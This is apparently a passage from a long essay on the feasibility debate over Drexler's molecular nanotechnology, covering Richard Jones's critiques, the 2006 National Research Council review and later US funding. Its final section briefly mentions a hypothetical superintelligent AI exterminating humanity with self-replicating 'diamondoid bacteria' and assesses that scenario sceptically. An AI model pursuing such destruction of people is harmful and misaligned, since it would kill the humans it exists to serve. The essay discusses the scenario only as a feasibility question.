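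Jones did not dispute that superlubricity exists, but he doubted that it would survive in such small parts. He argued that diamond is slippery partly because it is stiff, whereas a nanometre-sized piece is rather floppy at room temperature. When bonds stretch far enough to stop behaving like ideal springs, energy leaks from the intended motion into random vibration, which is heat. In 2009 he was still asking for simulations of this leakage in a properly designed machine. Freitas and Merkle replied under his post that they entirely agreed the simulations were needed and were looking for money to run them.

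All these simulations depend on the force field, the set of formulas for how atoms push and pull on one another. Peter Feibelman, in the Nottingham audience, said that in his experience force fields were typically terrible. Hall called that "pretty true". He was developing a new force field, and said he wouldn't trust his life to it until experiments had verified it.

### The motor and the seal

Drexler's electric motor works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. Its rotor picks up and gives off charge as it passes materials that hold their electrons with different strengths. The charge has to cross a small gap by quantum tunnelling, because surfaces in direct contact might stick. Jones admired the idea but pointed out that tunnelling is extremely sensitive to distance. The current typically changes about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres, so a wobble of 0.02 nanometres can change it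 by more than half. Moriarty added that metal atoms, which the motor seemed to need, move around a lot at room temperature.

When the physicist Laurence Eaves asked for a circuit diagram, Hall described a different motor, with fixed charges on the rotor and a rotating electric field from electrodes around it. He said the wires might be carbon nanotubes and that he and Drexler were still discussing the details. Forrest had already shown the audience a real motor from Alex Zettl's group, a gold plate turning on nested nanotubes. That motor shows that a nanotube bearing can carry an electrically driven rotor, but the group made it by etching rather than by assembling it atom by atom.

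Sealing the factory may be harder, because Drexler's machinery needs an extremely clean vacuum but must also take in raw material. A stray molecule between moving parts can react with them and leave fragments that react again. Forrest described Drexler's solution, the sorting rotor, a wheel with the factory's selective receptors as pockets around its rim. Molecules settle in the pockets on one side, the wheel turns, and a conveyor collects them on the other. Forrest acknowledged some remaining problems, including hydrogen that seeps through diamond-like walls and the occasional cosmic ray.

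Jones objected that the closest natural equivalents, the pumps in cell membranes, rely on flexibility to work and are far from perfectly selective. His demand for a rigid device that was 100% selective was too strict. When a reader suggested osmosis, Jones himself replied that he thought thermodynamics forbade perfect separation by that method. Another reader proposed a "six sigma" standard, usually taken to mean a few errors per million. That is much too lax for Drexler's factory, since an arm handling a million molecules a second would meet several strays every second. Three rotors in series would do better. If each let through one stray in a million, and they failed independently, only one stray in 10¹⁸ would get past all three. That is a reasonable target, but a design that could meet it is still needed.

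Freitas and Merkle said the gears of a medical robot would sit in sealed housings. Jones contrasted the robot with a computer chip, which survives in his untidy office because only electrical signals cross its casing, but the robot would have to exchange molecules with the body.

Cooling a factory might ease several of these problems. Jones wrote in the 2008 article, reprinted in part in Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, that machines confined to low temperatures and a vacuum would have an economic importance of "virtually nil". The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov disagreed in the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*. He argued that a plant that made solar cells and more factories with almost no labour would earn enough to cover the cost of its liquid helium. Jones answered that industrial processes needing either extreme cold or ultra-high vacuum were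 already "very, very painful and expensive", and that liquid nitrogen would only halve the vibration. Anissimov has the stronger argument, at least on the logic, because a large refrigeration bill would not make the factory worthless if it could do what its supporters say.

### The route and the money

For the sixth challenge, Jones cited Moriarty's letters as evidence of how hard the direct route through probe microscopes would be. The Ottawa group has since taken the first steps along that route. Jones was more sceptical of Drexler's preferred route through protein-like machinery because it would require moving between two incompatible environments and two incompatible design methods. He wrote, "I simply don't see how it could happen".

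Jones told readers to think of the six challenges as a referee's report on a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology. He would recommend rejecting it, but award $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants back in two years.

Nobody funded such a programme, and the two sides disagree about what that means. Freitas and Merkle estimated that funding for work on diamondoid machinery had averaged $150,000 a year or less over fifteen years. Jones thought money was not the real obstacle. He said that research on machines made of DNA had grown to several hundred people without any national initiative, because scientists saw promise in the early results. But Moriarty reported on Soft Machines that most nanoscientists he met knew nothing of Drexler beyond grey goo, so they can hardly have studied the designs and rejected them. The lack of progress is therefore only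 weak evidence that the machines would fail.

Jones wrote that he did not think Drexler's approach broke any laws of physics, although the contents page of IEEE Spectrum said that the robots "violate the laws of physics". He called *Nanosystems* a carefully written book with no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. But later research had superseded some of its estimates, and many vital components were still "black boxes". He judged Drexler's approach "the least likely to deliver results" of the possible routes to advanced nanomachines. He expected more from reusing the cell's own components or copying its methods in synthetic materials.

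Jones has not changed his mind much since. In a later interview, quoted at length in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he called himself both a fan and a critic of Drexler. He saw some progress on the first three challenges after Nanorex released its design software, but that progress seemed to have stopped around 2008, and he knew of no progress on the motor or the valve. He softened slightly on whether soft machines could lead to hard ones. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he still found it completely unclear how anyone would get from one to the other, but said he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

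## What the National Research Council concluded in 2006

While Jones was writing his imaginary referee's report, a committee of the National Research Council (NRC), the operating arm of the US National Academies, was reviewing the whole National Nanotechnology Initiative for Congress. The committee gave about four pages of its review to the kind of factories Drexler proposed, though Congress had not asked for exactly that.

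### A question about self-assembly

In May 2003 the House Committee on Science approved a bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, that required a "study on molecular manufacturing". Reviewers were to identify the main barriers and seek a consensus on whether the technology was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda. In the law it passed that November, Congress replaced this study with a one-time study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly".

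Self-assembly needed no such study, because chemists already used it every day. The trade newsletter *TNT Weekly* (2003) compared the study to investigating whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Its writers first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers, but people close to the bill told them the change was deliberate. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group that had backed the bill, was open about it. In remarks reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said "we already know what the bill asks for is possible", and that scientists had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". Although Congress had declined to examine whether self-replicating machines were feasible, it also ordered a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, and put guarding against such machines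 first on the list of topics.

The committee divided its official task into materials and devices, then brought the question back by adding a broader topic of its own, manufacturing systems that could build complex products from many components with molecular precision. According to The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, one reviewer said that if the committee ignored molecular manufacturing, "we can all go home!"

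### The workshop of February 2005

The committee heard both sides at a workshop in Washington. Keiper (2005), who attended, described it in *Molecules, machines and miracles*. Drexler showed an animation of a desktop factory, which he said was "not nanobots", "not goo" and "not magical". He compared the government's nanotechnology to a boulder and his own to a pocket watch. He admitted there was an enormous "implementation gap" between present tools and the factory, and complained that the NNI was discouraging anyone from closing it.

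Paul Schaudies, a microbiologist on the committee, asked how anyone could design such machinery when biologists still did not understand how cells work. Drexler answered that "engineers deal with the knowns" and do not need to solve every mystery first. He had made the same argument about protein folding in 1981. It is a good answer about cells, but engineers did not yet know how diamondoid parts would behave either.

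Don Eigler of IBM then attacked the whole idea. He had spelled out "IBM" in 35 xenon atoms, and suspected that he was the only speaker who had physically assembled a molecule without using chemistry or biology. He called molecular manufacturing "supposition, or speculation", compared its advocates to ancient Greeks imagining flight with feathers and wax, and said the country did not need an Apollo project for it. Drexler objected that such language would discourage researchers from proposing experiments. In a comment under Keiper's report, a supporter of Drexler's who had attended complained that Eigler had offered no technical criticism. The report doesn't include any, so Eigler's remarks are better evidence of what a leading experimenter thought than of any flaw in the designs.

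Peter Cummings of Vanderbilt University did raise a technical problem, that random fluctuations might make a tiny machine run backwards. For a simple machine that moves in steps, forward steps outnumber backward ones by a factor of

e^(E/kT)

where E is the energy the machine gives up as heat in each forward step and kT is the scale of thermal energy. If E is 10 kT, the machine slips back about once in 22,000 steps. At 20 kT it slips back about once in 500 million. In a factory that placed carbon atoms in pairs, spending 20 kT on each placement would add about 2 megajoules of heat per kilogram, less than a quarter of what the acetylene reaction releases anyway. Cummings himself conceded that the problem was "not a showstopper".

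Ralph Merkle, then at Georgia Tech, said the field lacked the will to consider bolder ideas. A committee member asked the panel what they would do with unlimited resources. Only Drexler replied, and his list was short and rather general for a programme that had been running for two decades. He wanted better tools, demonstrations that components could be assembled and would move, and a first-generation machine similar to a ribosome.

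### Why simple self-assembly runs out

In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's committee answered its official question by concluding that self-assembly is feasible for making materials and simple devices. Manufacturers already use it to make materials such as semi-permeable membranes and to help make simple devices such as medical sensors.

Complex products are harder because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. Suppose a product has N parts, each part goes wrong independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the product. The fraction that come out right is

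yield = (1 − p)^N

If a product has a million parts and the error rate is one in a million, about 37% of the products work. At an error rate of one in 100,000, only about one product in 22,000 works. Cooling the mixture reduces the errors, but the committee noted that cooling soon makes assembly unacceptably slow.

Factories and cells limit this problem by checking for errors as they build. Suppose a factory first assembles the same million parts into a thousand units of a thousand parts each. Even at one error in 100,000, 99% of the units are good. If the factory discards the rest and joins the good units with the same error rate, about 99% of the finished products work. This doesn't require better parts, but the factory must be able to recognise a bad unit.

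This argument doesn't count directly against Drexler's ten-stage production line, which was never simple self-assembly, but the arithmetic still applies. A factory that placed a kilogram of carbon two atoms at a time, at his best error rate of one in 10¹⁵, would misplace about 25 billion pairs. The product would have to tolerate these flaws, or the factory would have to find and remove them.

### Two other routes to atomic precision

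The committee also considered chipmaking, where engineers print patterns on silicon with light. The newest factories in 2006 made wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee calculated that if manufacturers kept halving the smallest dimension every five years, they would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years. Eight halvings would reduce 90 nanometres to 0.35 nanometres, slightly more than the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms.

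On that schedule, wires should be about 5.6 nanometres wide in 2026. Chipmakers now mass-produce "2-nanometre" chips, but the name no longer describes any dimension of the chip. The finest wires are roughly ten nanometres wide, so their width has halved about three times in twenty years instead of four. At that pace, the industry would reach the atomic scale towards 2060. The committee did not treat its figure as a firm forecast, and warned that silicon transistors stop working long before they shrink to a few atoms.

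Since the 1990s, experimenters had used a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, and an Australian group had used such patterns to place single phosphorus atoms in a crystal. The committee inferred that no fundamental physical barrier prevents lithography at atomic dimensions, but saw a "vast gulf" between these slow experiments and mass production. Even perfect lithography of this kind would only pattern the surface of a crystal, not make a free-standing gear.

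Its other example came from biology and is closer to the route Drexler preferred. Researchers had taken part of ATP synthase out of the cell, built it into an artificial device and given it a chemical switch, so that adding zinc stopped the motor and removing the zinc restarted it. Chemists had also made short chains of modified amino acids that hold a rigid shape. The committee wrote that many biotechnologists expected such systems to become the basis of future manufacturing. These experiments support the first stage of Drexler's plan, but they don't help with the step from protein machinery to diamond, which Jones could not imagine.

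### The verdict on Drexler's factory

The committee described Drexler's machines as highly miniaturised scanning probe microscopes, or as ribosomes re-engineered to build in two or three dimensions. To make large objects, the machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency. The committee acknowledged that *Nanosystems* gave arguments for all three that "make use of accepted scientific knowledge". It did not identify any physical law that the proposals broke or any calculation that was wrong.

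But it found the proposal difficult to evaluate, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in an experiment. Computer models can show that a structure would be stable once it exists, but they do not tell anyone how to build it. The committee concluded that four quantities "cannot be reliably predicted at this time":

| Quantity | What depends on it | What Drexler expected |
|---|---|---|
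| Range of chemical reaction cycles | Which materials the factory can make | Most reasonably stable structures |
| Error rate | How large and complex a product can be | One in 10¹² to one in 10¹⁵ |
| Speed | How much the factory makes in an hour | About a million operations a second for each arm |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | How much energy it wastes as heat | Far better than the average for living things |

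These four properties almost entirely determine whether the factory would be worth building. A machine that could carry out only three reactions, with one error in every hundred operations, would still be mechanosynthetic, but it would be of little use to industry. The committee therefore left open whether such machines would be laboratory curiosities, match the factory in *Nanosystems*, or fall somewhere in between. It also said that nobody could reliably predict the best line of research.

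The committee placed Drexler's work outside both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build more or less immediately. It suggested that the work might belong instead to a tradition of "visionary engineering analysis", and gave as its example a 1903 paper on space travel by the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. His central result was the rocket equation:

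Δv = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

A rocket's gain in speed, Δv, depends on its exhaust speed, u, and the ratio of its mass with fuel, m₀, to its mass without, m₁. Tsiolkovsky could work out from this that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen might reach space, although nobody flew a liquid-fuel rocket until 1926.

The comparison with Tsiolkovsky is flattering, but the committee was not predicting success. In the same sentence it mentioned studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. Tsiolkovsky's problem was also simpler, because his equation has two inputs and chemists could already estimate one of them, the exhaust speed, from the heat of burning hydrogen. The performance of Drexler's factory depends on dozens of reactions and on friction between parts that nobody has made.

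The committee advised funding research by investigators who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". It suggested choosing some basic experimental steps critical to the long-term goals, and designing proof-of-principle studies whose results would be useful in themselves. Jones had asked for something similar in his six challenges a few months earlier.

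The chapter is weakest where it reports opinion. The committee wrote that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do, which favours the sceptics. It also wrote that many scientists foresaw a future in which people could build nearly any stable chemical structure atom by atom, which favours Drexler. Neither statement deserves much weight, because the committee cited no survey for either.

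### Two readings of the same pages

Drexler's supporters were pleased. A writer who signed as Christine called the result "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, and asked for NNI funding to follow. She guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the NRC committee and Foresight's board, had played a large part in the chapter.

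In a 2010 summary reprinted in The New Atlantis, Drexler said the committee had found that his analysis rested on accepted science and addressed the major technical questions, that only experiments could settle the matter, and that research in this direction deserved support. Keiper thought this summary fair, and most of it is. The claim about "the major technical questions" goes too far. The committee said that Drexler had offered arguments about error rates, speed and efficiency, but that they did not amount to a research plan. "Deserved support" is also a little generous. None of the formal recommendations in the summary of the National Research Council's review, which cover subjects from budgets to toxicology, concerns molecular manufacturing. The advice on experiments appears only as a remark that such work would be "appropriate".

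A sceptic can cite the same chapter for the missing experiments, the "daunting" task of scaling up and the refusal to predict. These are enough to reject Drexler's 1986 statement that assemblers "definitely are feasible", but they don't show that the factory is impossible, because an error rate that nobody can predict may turn out to be low enough.

Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, when it reported that it had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy pointed out that the Society discussed the subject on only two pages and cited little there beyond the Drexler–Smalley letters, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides.

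### Whether the money followed

According to the Foresight Institute's *Recent commentary*, Drexler complained in 2010 that in three years he had seen no federal document that even acknowledged the committee's conclusions. Keiper wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" that the NRC wanted.

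Keiper's statement was not quite right, unless "Drexler's kind" means machines that press reactive molecules into place. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already given a Texas company a contract entitled "Feasibility of Atomically Precise Manufacturing", according to Zyvex Labs' *APMC Approach to Atomically Precise Manufacturing (APM)*. In 2008, DARPA and a Texas state fund together provided a larger award of $9.7 million, according to Nanowerk's *DARPA and technology fund award $9.7 million grant to atomically precise manufacturing* (2008). Zyvex used a microscope tip to remove hydrogen from silicon, planned to grow new material on the exposed spots, and hoped eventually to copy its own equipment this way. In 2015, DARPA also chose ten groups for a programme called Atoms to Product, which aimed to assemble atomic-scale pieces into practical components (DARPA, 2015).

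In December 2016 the Department of Energy came closer to what the committee had described by inviting proposals for atomically precise manufacturing, which it defined as production with every atom in its specified place. Zyvex Labs called this the first time a US agency had explicitly offered money for such work, though InterNano noted that the department had invited small businesses to propose such projects for several years. Zyvex gave much of the credit to David Forrest, who had defended Drexler's designs at Nottingham and now worked for the department.

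The Department of Energy's *Emerging Research Exploration* (2018) lists the winners. Five of the 24 projects were about atomically precise manufacturing, and together they received about $7.9 million:

- Zyvex would make flat, atomically precise materials.
- The University of Texas at Dallas would make microscope tips work 100 to 1,000 times faster.
- The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute would build billions of molecular printers, using DNA.
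- UCLA would make sharp tools for gripping and positioning molecules.
- Temple University would build catalysts from rigid molecular blocks.

The UCLA project is the closest to Drexler's programme. In a 2021 talk, *AMO's Program in Atomically Precise Manufacturing and Nanocarbon Metals*, Tina Kaarsberg of the Department of Energy said the team had made a diamondoid tool for extracting single atoms, but had lost time when a Canadian banknote company bought its partner. CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa company that later placed carbon on silicon, belongs to Canadian Bank Note. Kaarsberg also said that funding had peaked in 2018, at $10.5 million for small businesses and about $8 million for the larger projects. That total was a little over 1% of what the NNI had received in 2015.

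So some money did follow, about ten years late, and the agencies justified it by citing energy savings and better electronics. Later reviewers of the NNI did not have to reopen the question, because Congress had ordered a one-time study. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* for the 2016 review covers commercialisation, laboratories and skilled workers, and does not mention molecular manufacturing.

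### What writers on AI risk made of it

In 2015 Open Philanthropy examined the technology as a possible global catastrophic risk in its own right, because cheap desktop factories could make drones or uranium centrifuges. It correctly read the NRC chapter as inconclusive and observed that the committee had found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. It thought policy research might achieve little until scientists agreed on whether the technology was feasible. It mentioned artificial intelligence only when suggesting further study of how such factories might affect AI development. Drexler and Phoenix told the investigators that a dangerous version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and an agreed path. Jones and Moriarty expected it to take longer. Nobody had built such a factory by 2025, but nobody had made the investment that Drexler and Phoenix's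 estimate assumed.

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, described a superintelligent AI that wipes out humanity with "diamondoid bacteria", solar-powered machines that multiply using elements from the air. These machines would have to live and replicate outdoors, in the conditions Jones thought most hostile to rigid machinery, which is much harder than running a factory in a clean vacuum. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed, wrongly, that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

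In 2023 a computational physicist investigated the scenario for an online forum and asked Moriarty what had happened to his experiments. Moriarty replied that his group had spent ten months on diamond, obtained only a few poor images and switched to silicon. The physicist guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. AI could speed up calculations and help tune microscopes, but people would still have to prepare samples, order parts and find out why experiments failed. Some readers objected that the limits of present methods are little guide to what a far more capable AI could do.

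The objection is partly fair, and the physicist had deliberately considered only the next decade or so, without an intelligence explosion. But the NRC committee thought there were too few measurements to test Drexler's theory against. A cleverer designer would need those measurements too, unless simulation became accurate enough to replace them. The Ottawa results suggest that it is not yet accurate enough, because the calculated bond strengths were only a rough guide to which bond would break.

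Those results have also made part of the 2023 assessment out of date. The physicist wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. Within three years the Ottawa team had placed hundreds, though on silicon, not diamond. AI systems like the one at Oak Ridge may take over some of the manual work, but nobody has yet measured an error rate for making a diamondoid part.
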